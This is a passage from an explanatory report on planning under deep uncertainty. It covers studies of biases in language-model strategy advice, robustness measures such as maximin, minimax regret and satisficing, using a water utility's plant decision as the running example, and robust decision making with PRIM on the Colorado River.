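A model's list can also overrepresent strategies that are popular in its training data. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Harvard Business Review), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had models choose between two options in seven common business dilemmas, such as whether to compete on price or on a distinctive product. They ran each dilemma 50 times with ChatGPT, GPT-5 (through its developer interface), Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral. Almost all the models tended to choose distinctive products over low prices, helping workers with AI over replacing them, and the long term over the short term.

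Giving ChatGPT more context made surprisingly little difference. In over 15,000 further trials, the researchers described companies ranging from a technology startup to a traditional construction firm, sometimes in detail, and the share of favored answers moved by 11% on average. The dilemmas have no answer key, so we can't say which answers were wrong. But if the advice barely changes between a startup and a construction firm, the model can't be making much use of the facts about each company.

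When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it often recommended doing both, which Romasanta and colleagues call the "hybrid trap". This is a reason to be wary of advice to build the plant in stages, since "build some now and more later" sounds balanced for any utility. In the example, the payoffs support staging. An advisor that recommends it without any payoffs may just be choosing a compromise.

Language models also often recommend AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models (seven open, including Qwen3.6-27B, and four closed) 100 requests for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of the top-five lists, usually in first place. This doesn't prove a bias, because AI may have been good advice, so they also asked the models to estimate salaries. Replacing an ordinary job title with a closely matched AI title,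 with every other detail the same, raised the estimate by 10%, while the official figures for the same pairs of jobs differed by only 2.7%. Those figures are prevailing wages, a standard rate that can be lower than what employers actually pay, so I would put more weight on the third test, in which the models overestimated the number of graduates from AI programs by about 28% more than for similar computing programs.

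The water utility's high-demand scenario depends largely on data centers. The study did not cover water demand, but a model that inflates estimates for anything labeled AI could plausibly inflate the demand estimate too, which would make the large plant look better than it should.

Models also favor some values over others, which affects the choice of measures. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) had 17 models choose among ten answers to each of 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each answer fitting the values of a different group of cultures. All 17 chose the Nordic answer most often, 20% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. One of OpenAI's models wrote all the answers, so the Nordic ones may just have been better written.

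### Ignoring most of the brief

Even a detailed brief may have little influence on the options a model suggests. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) generated 1,000 fictional investors whose age, income, savings and other traits varied almost independently. GPT-4o and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4 each recommended a portfolio for every investor from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo fitted simple statistical models to predict the recommendations from the investors' traits and measured how much each trait contributed.

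In most of the models, the investor's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. The sum of the squares of each trait's share measures how concentrated the weight is. It would be 0.1 for ten equally important traits and 1 for a single decisive trait. GPT-4o's stock recommendations scored 0.78. The GPT-5.4 models did better overall, and the largest of them spread the weight more evenly.

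Risk tolerance should probably count for a lot, though there is no agreed figure for how much. Still, a good adviser would hardly treat a retiree and a 30-year-old alike just because both said "moderate". By analogy, an AI adviser given a ten-page brief that says "our board is cautious" might offer the standard cautious options and give little weight to the page about the utility's debts.

### What widens a list

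The simplest remedy is to keep asking the model for more answers. Kirsten and colleagues used questions that ask for a person's name, and compared asking the same question ten separate times with three other ways of getting ten answers. For the median model, requesting ten answers at once produced 51 more distinct names in total than asking separately. Asking "Can you suggest a different person?" after each answer produced 83 more, and listing the earlier names as off limits produced 85 more. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, did little. Under repeated prompting, however, 22% of the rounds added no new valid name, and 71% of the names from the small Qwen 2.5 model were invalid. The later items on a long list therefore need more checking.

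Deng and colleagues varied the sessions' starting points by giving each one the viewpoint of a different ordinary person, drawn at random from a public collection that includes a retired politician who campaigned for library funding. The 99 sessions then covered 208 combinations, as many as the human participants had. Using famous fitness entrepreneurs instead produced only 164, perhaps because the model associates them with similar ideas. However, the ordinary viewpoints made each list narrower, since everything in it came from the same persona.

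To widen the individual lists, they had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from each other, and only then describe the ideas in full. The table compares 83 lists of ten ideas from each source:

| Source of the ideas | Combinations covered |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o, titles first | 152 |
| People, titles first | 184 |
| People | 196 |
| GPT-4o, titles first, with ordinary viewpoints | 240 |

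The ranking of the conditions was the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding titles to the viewpoints helped less when the model gave its ideas one by one, so part of the gain may come from producing all ten at once. The researchers did not determine how variety relates to feasibility and usefulness, so someone still has to screen the ideas for both.

Other remedies had less effect. In the Harvard Business Review study, asking for pros and cons, assigning a role or promising a reward barely changed the two strongest preferences. The other five shifted by about 22%, but mostly because the researchers had reversed the order of the options, so most of the shift is not evidence of better reasoning. In the investment study, web search had mixed effects. It made GPT-4o's cash recommendations depend much less on a single trait, but its stock recommendations slightly more. With the GPT-5.4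 models, it made different clients' portfolios more alike.

### A procedure for the water utility

These results suggest a way of working, although nobody has tested the whole procedure.

Each board member and engineer should write down strategies and worries alone before seeing anything from the model, because examples are hard to ignore. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people borrowed from examples even after being told not to.

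The next step is to ask the model for mechanisms before asking for strategies. All four strategies in the payoff table use one mechanism, which is changing how much treatment capacity the utility builds and when. The utility could also reduce demand by repairing leaks or charging more in summer, buy treated water from a neighbor, or make large customers pay for the capacity they reserve whether they use it or not. Asking the model in fresh sessions to take the viewpoint of a tenant who struggles with the water bill, a bond analyst, a fire chief or a farmer downstream can add to this list. Some ideas will fail quickly. If the neighbor has no water to spare, the leak repairs are already in the demand forecast, and the developers refuse to pay in advance, the board still has only its original four strategies, but it knows why these alternatives won't work.

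The next step is to add a strategy that rejects an assumption all the others share. The four plant strategies assume that the utility must serve every customer, so the opposite is to refuse new industrial connections beyond the present capacity. The board can cross this strategy out if the law forbids the utility to refuse customers. Romasanta and colleagues recommend asking a model for the strongest case for the option it tends to neglect, though they report no test of this. They also suggest a separate prompt for each option, because models tend to hedge or blend options when they see several together.

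After that, ask what future would ruin each plan:

| Strategy | A future that would ruin it |
| --- | --- |
| Build large | The developers withdraw after construction has started |
| Build small | Several data centers sign up just after the plant opens |
| Build in stages | A housing project takes the land for the second stage |
| Wait | Demand jumps, and permits for a new plant take six years |

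The answers about land and permits are useful because the payoff table has no column for either. The 70 million for building in stages at high demand holds only if the utility can build the later stages. Both factors belong under X, and the scenarios should include futures with land or permit problems.

Finally, the people who wrote the first lists should compare them with the model's and add whatever is missing. They can also check the uncertainties against a published guide. WaterISAC's *New Reports Help Utilities Prepare for Climate Hazards and other Future Uncertainties* (2026) announces a beginner's guide from the Water Utility Climate Alliance that covers climate, socioeconomic and financial uncertainties. Local knowledge is harder to look up. For example, the plant's operator might remember that the proposed site flooded in 1987, but that may not be recorded in any document available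 to the model.

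## Scoring strategies across scenarios

An advisor can use a robustness measure to compare strategies. The measure combines each strategy's payoffs across the scenarios into a single score, but the best-scoring strategy can change if someone raises the performance goal or adds another strategy to the list.

### Three measures

Write *P*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of strategy *a* in scenario *s*. Maximin scores each strategy by its worst payoff, and the highest score wins:

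worst payoff(*a*) = min over *s* of *P*(*a*, *s*)

Minimax regret scores each strategy by its largest regret, and the lowest score wins. Here *b* stands for any strategy on the list:

largest regret(*a*) = max over *s* of [(max over *b* of *P*(*b*, *s*)) − *P*(*a*, *s*)]

Satisficing robustness is the share of scenarios in which a strategy reaches a goal *g*:

share(*a*, *g*) = (number of scenarios with *P*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *g*) / (number of scenarios)

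This last measure is also called Starr's domain criterion (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018, *Robustness Metrics*). The table applies all three measures to the utility's strategies, with payoffs in millions of dollars.

| Strategy | Worst payoff | Regret at low demand | Regret at middle demand | Regret at high demand | Largest regret | Scenarios with at least 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
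| Build large | 20 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 80 | 2 of 3 |
| Build small | 10 | 20 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 2 of 3 |
| Build in stages | 60 | 40 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 3 of 3 |
| Wait | -60 | 0 | 50 | 160 | 160 | 1 of 3 |

Maximin and minimax regret rank all four strategies in the same order here, but this is partly luck. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) shows how they differ when a planner knows the results of two treatments only within bounds. Suppose the utility can choose between two water-saving programs, the first worth anywhere from 0 to 100 million and the second from 10 to 30 million, and the two results don't depend on each other. Maximin picks the second program because its worst result is 10 million rather than 0. Minimax regret picks the first because its largest regret is 30 million (if it is worth 0 and the second is worth 30), while the second program's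 is 90 million (if it is worth 10 and the first is worth 100).

If the utility can try different programs in different neighborhoods, Manski's formula for minimax regret assigns 75% of the neighborhoods to the first program and 25% to the second. This lowers the largest regret to 22.5 million. Maximin still assigns every neighborhood to the second program.

Maximin also gives odd results when every option does terribly in one scenario, a problem that Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. If the utility's table also included a severe drought, with payoffs of −202 for the large plant, −200 for the small one, −201 for building in stages and −199 for waiting, the maximin choice would be waiting. Compared with building in stages, waiting would gain the board 2 million in the drought and cost it 130 million if demand is high. Building in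 stages would still be the minimax regret choice, because the regrets in the drought are at most 3 million.

Under both rules, the answer can depend on very few scenarios. Suppose the board only has to choose the size of the plant, and in each scenario the cost first falls and then rises as the plant gets bigger. Anderson and Zachary's result implies that two scenarios are enough to determine the answer, even if the advisor has tested thousands. An advisor that uses either rule should name the scenarios that determined the answer, so that the board can judge whether they are plausible.

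### The goal matters

Satisficing uses every scenario, but the board must set a goal, and the ranking can depend heavily on that choice. The next table shows how many of the three scenarios each strategy meets the goal in.

| Goal | Build large | Build small | Build in stages | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 65 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
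| 95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Building in stages meets a goal of 60 million in every scenario but fails in all of them once the goal is above 75 million. With a goal of 80 million, the small plant looks like the most robust choice, although it earns only 10 million if demand is high. With a goal of 10 million, three of the four strategies tie.

McPhail and colleagues treat a very high goal as a sign of strong risk aversion. In this table, such a goal has the opposite effect, because only the two big gambles, the large plant and waiting, ever reach 95 million.

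Pass/fail scoring also ignores how far a result falls above or below the goal. With a goal of 80 million, the small plant would still pass in two of the three scenarios even if it lost 500 million at high demand. So the board should set the goal before seeing any scores and base it on something outside the table, such as the income the utility needs to pay its bondholders. The advisor can then report whether a slightly higher or lower goal would change the ranking.

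### How an unwanted option changes the choice

Minimax regret doesn't require a goal, but its choice can change when a strategy is added, as it did when selling water rights was added to the utility's list. The new strategy raises the best payoff in a scenario, which increases the regret of every other strategy in that scenario.

Suppose the buyer lowers the offer, so that selling would earn 160 million at low demand instead of 200 million. It would still earn nothing at middle demand and lose 100 million at high demand. At the advisor's original odds of 30%, 50% and 20%, selling has an expected value of 28 million, the lowest of the five strategies. The board would reject it at once, and yet the size of the offer affects which plant the rule recommends:

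| Strategy | Largest regret without the sale | With a sale worth 160 at low demand | With a sale worth 250 at low demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build large | 80 | 140 | 230 |
| Build small | 90 | 90 | 170 |
| Build in stages | 40 | 100 | 190 |
| Wait | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Sell water rights | not listed | 200 | 200 |

Although nothing about the plants has changed, an offer of 160 million still switches the choice from building in stages to the small plant. An offer of 250 million switches it to waiting, which was the worst of the original four options by this measure.

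The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He felt that an undesirable strategy should not affect the choice among the others, a principle that decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Minimax regret can violate this principle. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a strategy is the sole best choice in even one scenario, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. In the utility's table, waiting, the small plant and the large plant each meet this condition.

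The head of construction, who wants the large plant, could exploit this. He could propose a giant regional plant that would lose 100 million at low demand, earn nothing at middle demand and earn 160 million at high demand. The board would turn it down, but having it on the list would raise the largest regret of building in stages to 90 million. The large plant's largest regret would still be 80 million, so the large plant would win.

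A language model can cause the same problem without anyone intending it. If it lists many options, some will probably be long shots with extremely high payoffs in one scenario. If the model has also guessed the payoffs, the highest figure in each column is likely to be too high, because of the optimizer's curse. A careless estimate for an option nobody wants can then determine which plant the utility builds.

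Changing the regret formula will not easily solve this. Anderson and Zachary show that if a score depends continuously on the regrets, never improves when a regret grows, and satisfies Chernoff's principle, then it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. They suggest that comparing each payoff with the median in its column, instead of the best, is harder to manipulate. In the example, this helps only partly. Adding the sale to the list still moves the small plant ahead of building in stages, because it changes the median too, but raising the offer from 160 to 250 million has no further effect.

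Many new strategies can be added without changing the existing regrets. If at least one existing strategy does as well as the new one or better in each scenario, even if it is a different strategy each time, the column maximums stay the same and so do the regrets. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a formal version of this weaker principle, independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, as one of the axioms that characterize a form of minimax regret. Adding five similar versions of the staged plan therefore cannot distort the result if none of them is the best choice in any scenario.

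This suggests an easy check. The advisor should first remove strategies that the utility could not or would not carry out. It should then find the strategy with the highest payoff in each scenario, leave these strategies out one at a time, and see whether the recommendation changes. Maximin and satisficing are useful for comparison because adding a strategy doesn't change the scores of the others under either rule.

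The advisor should also consider related projects together. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, each of two projects costs 3 million in one scenario and saves 4 million in the other. A board that uses minimax regret to assess either project alone would approve it, because the largest possible regret is 3 million if the project goes ahead and 4 million if it doesn't. If the board assesses both together, it would approve only one. A manager who asks an advisor about one project per conversation could therefore end up with a program that would fail the same test as a whole.

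### The case for keeping regret

Manski does not think Chernoff's objection is a good reason to give up minimax regret. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he notes that Chernoff's whole argument is a short passage about what Chernoff feels a reasonable rule should do. He replies that breaking the principle never leads to a dominated choice, meaning one that another option at least matches in every scenario and beats in at least one. The small plant may be an odd choice once the sale is added to the list, but it is not dominated, since it beats building in stages at low and middle demand.

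The reply shows that the damage is limited, but it doesn't make the switch easier to explain to a board. Savage's case for regret as a compromise within a group is stronger. If the finance director expects low demand and learns that the utility could sell its rights for 160 million, she does give up more than before if the utility builds in stages.

A stronger argument for minimax regret is that it can use evidence that maximin ignores. Suppose a new filter would either save the utility 10 million or cost it 10 million compared with the current one, and a pilot test gives the right answer 90% of the time. The board can ignore the test and keep the old filter, for a payoff of zero, or follow the test, which earns 9 million on average if the new filter is good and loses 1 million on average if it is bad. Under maximin, the board would ignore the test because zero is better than a loss of 1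 million, and it would do the same even if the test were right 99% of the time. Under minimax regret, the board would follow the test because its largest regret would be 1 million, compared with 10 million for ignoring it.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policy maker who chooses between a new policy and the status quo when even unlimited data may not reveal the right choice. For example, a government may have trial results only from other countries. They prove a general result that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, chose minimax regret for their model of learning because a maximin decision maker would assume that the data are worthless.

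Both papers also find drawbacks to regret. When the data leave enough uncertainty, Montiel Olea and colleagues find that infinitely many rules minimize the largest regret, and all of them sometimes choose the policy at random. They single out the rule that randomizes least often, but a public utility may not want to decide on a treatment plant at random at all.

Che and colleagues find that a person who follows minimax regret learns slowly. In their simplest case, the person considers two answers equally likely and receives one report, which could be anywhere from no better than a coin toss to perfectly reliable. Minimax regret raises the probability of the reported answer to 75%. With many reports, the person eventually learns the truth, but always reacts less strongly than someone who knows how reliable the reports are. This caution guards against bad data, and the slower learning seems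 worth accepting when the alternative is to ignore data altogether.

Anderson and Zachary report that the UK's National Grid includes a minimax-regret analysis, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly decision about which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. They think the rule is attractive partly because it provides a clear procedure. Such decisions can be worth a lot of money to particular firms, and a fixed rule helps to avoid suspicion of favoritism. This makes the possibility of gaming the rule more awkward.

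### Info-gap robustness

Info-gap theory, which Ben-Haim developed, asks how wrong a best guess can be before a strategy misses its goal. It needs a best guess, a goal *g* and a way to measure distance from the guess:

info-gap robustness(*a*, *g*) = the largest distance *d* such that *P*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *g* for every *s* within *d* of the best guess

To apply this to the utility, we assume that the three levels of demand are one step apart and that payoffs change linearly between them. The best guess is middle demand, and the goal is a payoff of 50 million. The small plant still meets the goal if demand is up to half a step higher than the best guess, because its payoff falls from 90 million at middle demand to 10 million at high demand and reaches 50 million halfway. The large plant meets it if demand is up to a quarter of a step lower. Building in stages meets the goal over the whole range.

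The results look quite different with another best guess:

| Strategy | Best guess: low demand | Best guess: middle demand | Best guess: high demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build large | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Build small | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Build in stages | whole range | whole range | whole range |
| Wait | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

This is why critics call the measure local. McPhail and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because, they argue, it tests robustness only around an expected future and is therefore unsuited to deep uncertainty. A strategy that fails just beyond the expected future gets no credit for succeeding everywhere further out. They add that the method assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. The utility would have to decide, for example, how large an error in the price of concrete equals one step of demand.

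Sniedovich (2008), in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, complains that both editions of the main book on info-gap overlook Wald's maximin, which he considers almost synonymous with robustness against severe uncertainty. Info-gap resembles maximin in that a strategy passes at a given distance only if its worst payoff within that distance meets the goal.

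The criticism that the method is local is fair for the treatment plant, because the board has no good guess. It matters less for something like next year's chemical spending. The utility knows roughly what it will spend, so it can sensibly ask how far prices could rise before it goes over budget.

### How often the measures disagree

A small invented table can make any measure look bad, so it helps to look at real planning problems too. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman and colleagues set out a taxonomy of methods for water planning. According to McPhail and colleagues' summary of the results, two regret measures tended to agree, but choosing between regret and satisficing measures could significantly change the decision.

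McPhail and colleagues also summarize a 2016 study by Giuliani and Castelletti, who applied five classic rules to the operation of Lake Como in Italy. They found that an analyst who picks a rule that doesn't match the decision maker's preferences can underestimate how well the system will perform. In 2007, by contrast, Lempert and Collins got similar results from expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret measure.

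McPhail and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used three planning problems:

- Water supply in southern Adelaide, with 72 options and 125 scenarios.
- The operation of Lake Como for flood control and irrigation, with 19 options and 28 scenarios.
- Flood protection on the Waas, a hypothetical river modeled on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 options and 3,000 scenarios.

The table gives the share of option pairs that two measures ranked in the same order. "Plain average" means the equally weighted average over all scenarios, and "maximax" means judging each option by its best result.

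| Measures | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Minimax regret and plain average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

The figure for maximin in Adelaide is low because many of the options had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, meaning that supply failed to meet demand in every year. Maximin therefore scored these options as equal, while minimax regret could still tell them apart, so much of the disagreement comes from ties rather than reversed rankings.

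The 6% for irrigation at Lake Como is close to a complete reversal. "Undesirable deviations" adds up how far an option falls below its own median result in the worse half of the scenarios, so consistency improves an option's score more than good results do. McPhail and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the loss of snowmelt, which hurts the operating policies unevenly across the climate scenarios.

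The second row is the most surprising because minimax regret ranked at least 89% of pairs the same way as a plain average, which is expected value with equal probabilities. For these problems, the simpler calculation would have given nearly the same ranking. The two rules also agree in the utility's table, where building in stages has the highest plain average, at 68 million.

The choice of measure can still matter. With 72 options there are 2,556 pairs, so 5% disagreement affects about 128 of them, possibly including the top pair. The options also came from earlier optimizations, so there were probably few obviously bad ones to separate. McPhail and colleagues give no agreement figures for satisficing, the measure whose results depend most on a number the user chooses.

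### Which measure to use

McPhail and colleagues recommend starting from what the decision maker cares about. Satisficing fits if a city must not run out of water, and planners on the Colorado River have used it this way. Regret is a better fit if the worry is paying for unneeded capacity. The more severe a failure would be, the more weight the extreme scenarios deserve. A board that finds the single worst case too strict can use the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum. This made little difference in the three planning problems, where the two versions matched on at least 96% of pairs.

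The weaknesses of each measure suggest what to check before relying on it:

| The board's main concern | Measure | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting a fixed requirement | Satisficing | Does a slightly different goal change the ranking? |
| Overbuilding or underbuilding | Minimax regret | Does the choice survive without each strategy that is best in some scenario? |
| Surviving the worst case | Maximin | Do the strategies differ much in their worst scenarios? |
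| Errors in a forecast it mostly trusts | Info-gap | Does another reasonable best guess give the same answer? |

Using more than one robustness measure takes an advisor almost no extra work. In *How robust is a robust policy?*, Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt recommend doing so after designing a European energy policy with five measures. They found it particularly useful to report the average result and the spread around it separately, because a combined score doesn't show the tradeoff between them.

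Software can also measure how closely the rankings agree. The *rapid.robustness.analysis package* uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the utility's table, maximin and minimax regret have a tau of 1. Maximin and satisficing have a tau of 0.91 with a goal of 50 million and −0.55 with a goal of 80 million. Most boards won't need these figures, but when tau is negative, the advisor should explain the conflict in plain terms: "Building in stages is the only plan that earns more than 20 million at every level of demand. If you need 80 million, it never earns that much, but the small plant does unless demand is high."

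## Testing strategies in thousands of futures: robust decision making on the Colorado River

All the scores so far are based on only three levels of demand and leave out other problems, such as failing to get the land for the later stages. Robust decision making (RDM), the method of testing and revising strategies that Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a way to find such weaknesses.

### The loop

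RDM has six steps, and analysts often go through the first five several times.

1. Propose one or more strategies. They can come from the board, an engineer or a language model. They can also come from an optimizer, a program that tries many combinations of levers and keeps those that can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another.
2. Simulate every strategy in the same wide range of futures. The futures should cover the possibilities without large gaps, and nobody has to say how likely each one is.
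3. Score each strategy, for instance by the share of futures in which it meets a goal.
4. Search the results for the conditions under which a promising strategy fails.
5. Revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, or add a new one, and go back to step 2.
6. When revisions stop helping much, compare what each remaining strategy gains and gives up, and let the decision makers choose.

The analysts consider probabilities only at the end, if at all. They ask whether the conditions that would make a particular strategy fail are likely enough to worry about, which is usually easier than estimating how likely every future is.

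### Finding the conditions of failure

Suppose the utility plans to build in stages and wants to earn at least 50 million. It doesn't yet own the land for the later stages, and the purchase could take up to eight years longer than planned. Each year of delay costs nothing at low demand, 5 million at middle demand and 10 million at high demand. If payoffs change evenly between these levels, five levels of demand and five lengths of delay give 25 futures, with these payoffs in millions of dollars:

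| Demand | No delay | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Between low and middle | 67.5 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| Middle | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 |
| Between middle and high | 72.5 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| High | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | -10 |

The plan misses its goal in nine of the 25 futures, all toward the lower right. That pattern is easy to see here, but it would be hard to see among 1,200 futures that differ in a dozen ways. Scenario discovery uses computers to find such patterns. One algorithm for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Bryant and Lempert adapted to the purpose in 2010.

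PRIM looks for a "box", meaning a range of values for one or more factors, that contains mostly failures. It starts with a box that holds every future. It then considers cutting a thin slice off either end of each factor's range, makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and repeats. The method is "patient" because the slices are thin, so no single cut matters very much. Two figures describe each box:

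density = failures in the box / futures in the box

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

In the small example, a slice is a whole row or column of the table. The first cut could remove either the low-demand row or the no-delay column, since each has five futures and no failures. Starting with the column gives this sequence:

| What PRIM removes | Futures left | Failures left | Density | Coverage |
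| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 25 | 9 | 36% | 100% |
| No delay | 20 | 9 | 45% | 100% |
| 2-year delays | 15 | 9 | 60% | 100% |
| Low demand | 12 | 9 | 75% | 100% |
| Demand between low and middle | 9 | 8 | 89% | 89% |
| Middle demand | 6 | 6 | 100% | 67% |

The analyst chooses where to stop. The box with nine futures gives a rule that a board can remember: the staged plan is likely to fail if demand reaches at least the middle level and the land comes at least four years late. This rule catches eight of the nine failures and raises one false alarm. The last box has no false alarms, but it would make a poor warning because it misses a third of the failures.

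The failures form a rough triangle in the table, so any rectangular box must include some successes or leave out some failures. An exact boundary would be more accurate but harder to discuss in a meeting.

The board can also use the rule to revise the plan. If the utility bought the land now for an extra 4 million, the plan would earn between 56 and 71 million and meet the goal in all 25 futures. The board would waste the 4 million in the nine futures where demand is low or there is no delay.

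A probability helps here. If the nine futures in the box are equally likely, a delay costs 45 million on average in those futures, so buying the land is worthwhile if the chance of ending up in the box is above 4/45, or about 9%. Savings outside the box would lower this threshold. The board only has to agree on whether the chance is above or below 9%. The next round would test the revised plan against something else, such as a drought or a jump in the price of concrete.

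### The decision on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, farther downstream behind Hoover Dam. The 2007 operating rules were due to expire in 2026, so the bureau, which runs the dams for the federal government, had to work out how much water to release from Lake Powell each year and how far to cut deliveries from Lake Mead during shortages.

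The Colorado River analysis used the methods in this section on a very large scale. Specialists ran simulation models and a search algorithm to support decisions, and their tools did not include a language-model advisor.

Deep uncertainty about the river's flow motivated the approach. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), on decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), explains that scientists expect a drier future but do not agree on how dry, how soon, or with what probability. The usual analysis would take one set of simulated flows and report the percentage in which Lake Powell falls too low, but that percentage can change a lot depending on the set used. Planners overlook real dangers if the set is too wet, and may impose unnecessary water cuts if it is too dry.

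The draft plan of January 2026 had five alternatives, which correspond to strategies in this report's terms:

- No Action goes back roughly to the practice before 2007, with a fixed release from Lake Powell in most years. The law requires the agency to include it.
- Basic Coordination is a modest plan that needs no new agreements among water users.
- Supply Driven releases 65% of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. Natural flow is what the river would carry if nobody upstream used or stored any water.
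- Enhanced Coordination sets releases according to the levels of both lakes, recent flows and deliveries downstream.
- Maximum Operational Flexibility draws on a proposal by conservation groups. It looks at storage across seven reservoirs and allows the deepest cuts.

### Scoring 1,200 futures

The agency began with 400 traces, each a possible sequence of flows from 2027 through 2060. It combined each trace with three starting reservoir levels, which gave 1,200 futures for each alternative. The agency deliberately included traces with conditions outside the historical record.

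The agency scored the alternatives with the satisficing measure. Each performance goal had four parts: a quantity to track, a threshold, the preferred side of the threshold, and how often the quantity must be on that side. One goal, for example, was for the monthly level of Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in 100% of months, so a plan fails in any future where it misses that level in even one of the 408 months. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity and can release water only through outlets that may not be reliable under long use, so the 3,500-foot threshold leaves a margin of 10 feet.

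The table combines results from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026), which covers Lake Powell, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), which adds Lake Mead. The goal for Lake Mead was to stay above 975 feet in every month. Water volumes are in millions of acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep, and the normal share of Arizona, California and Nevada together is 7.5 million.)

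| Alternative | Largest planned cut | Futures in which Powell meets its goal | Futures in which Mead meets its goal | Powell likely fails if the driest ten years average less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 87% | 79% | 8.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 82% | 75% | 8.9 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 25% | 58% | 11.7 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 24% | 71% | 11.9 |
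| No Action | 0.6 | 20% | 25% | 11.9 |

The last column came from PRIM. The analysts described each future by 15 streamflow statistics, such as the driest single year or the average of the wettest five years. They used PRIM in an unusually simple way, running it on one statistic at a time so that the results would be easy to interpret. For each statistic and alternative, they looked for cutoffs at which at least 90% of the futures on the safe side met the goal, and chose the cutoff with the share closest to 90%. They then picked the statistic that best predicted failures on average across the alternatives. For Lake Powell at 3,500 feet, this was the average flow over the driest ten years.

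In the terms of the small example, the box here holds successes and the rule sets its density at about 90%, so that figure doesn't apply to predictions of failure. Those can be less accurate. For Supply Driven, though, they must be right more than two-thirds of the time, because over 75% of the traces contain a ten-year drought this severe and only 24% of the futures succeed.

The most useful result is Supply Driven's threshold of 11.9 million acre-feet, because people can compare it with the record. The worst ten years so far, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so the plan would probably fail if that decade were repeated. Enhanced Coordination would probably hold until a ten-year drought averaged 8.9 million, about a quarter below the worst on record.

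### What the scores depend on

The 24% score for Supply Driven depends on the mix of traces in the ensemble, so it is not the plan's probability of working. The Bureau of Reclamation included many severe droughts to see how the alternatives behave in them, and a wetter ensemble would have raised every score. The Bureau therefore used the scores only to rank the alternatives. The cutoff of 11.9 million depends much less on the mix of traces, so it is the better figure to show a decision maker who distrusts the ensemble.

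The ranking also depends on the goal. If Lake Powell has to stay above 3,525 feet in 90% of months, Enhanced Coordination succeeds in 85% of futures and Maximum Operational Flexibility in 78%, so the top two swap places. Both outperform the other three alternatives by a wide margin under either goal, which is a safer conclusion than which of the two is better.

A third assumption is how much water people upstream of Lake Powell will want. The main analysis varied flows and starting levels but used one official demand schedule, which rises from 5.46 million acre-feet in 2027 to 5.99 million in 2060. The Bureau of Reclamation repeated the simulations with five other assumptions about demand. The next table shows how the scores for Lake Powell change if demand stays constant at the lowest or highest level tested.

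| Alternative | Official schedule | Constant 4.5 million | Constant 6.0 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 95% | 88% |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 86% | 80% |
| Basic Coordination | 25% | 37% | 24% |
| Supply Driven | 24% | 62% | 19% |
| No Action | 20% | 28% | 18% |

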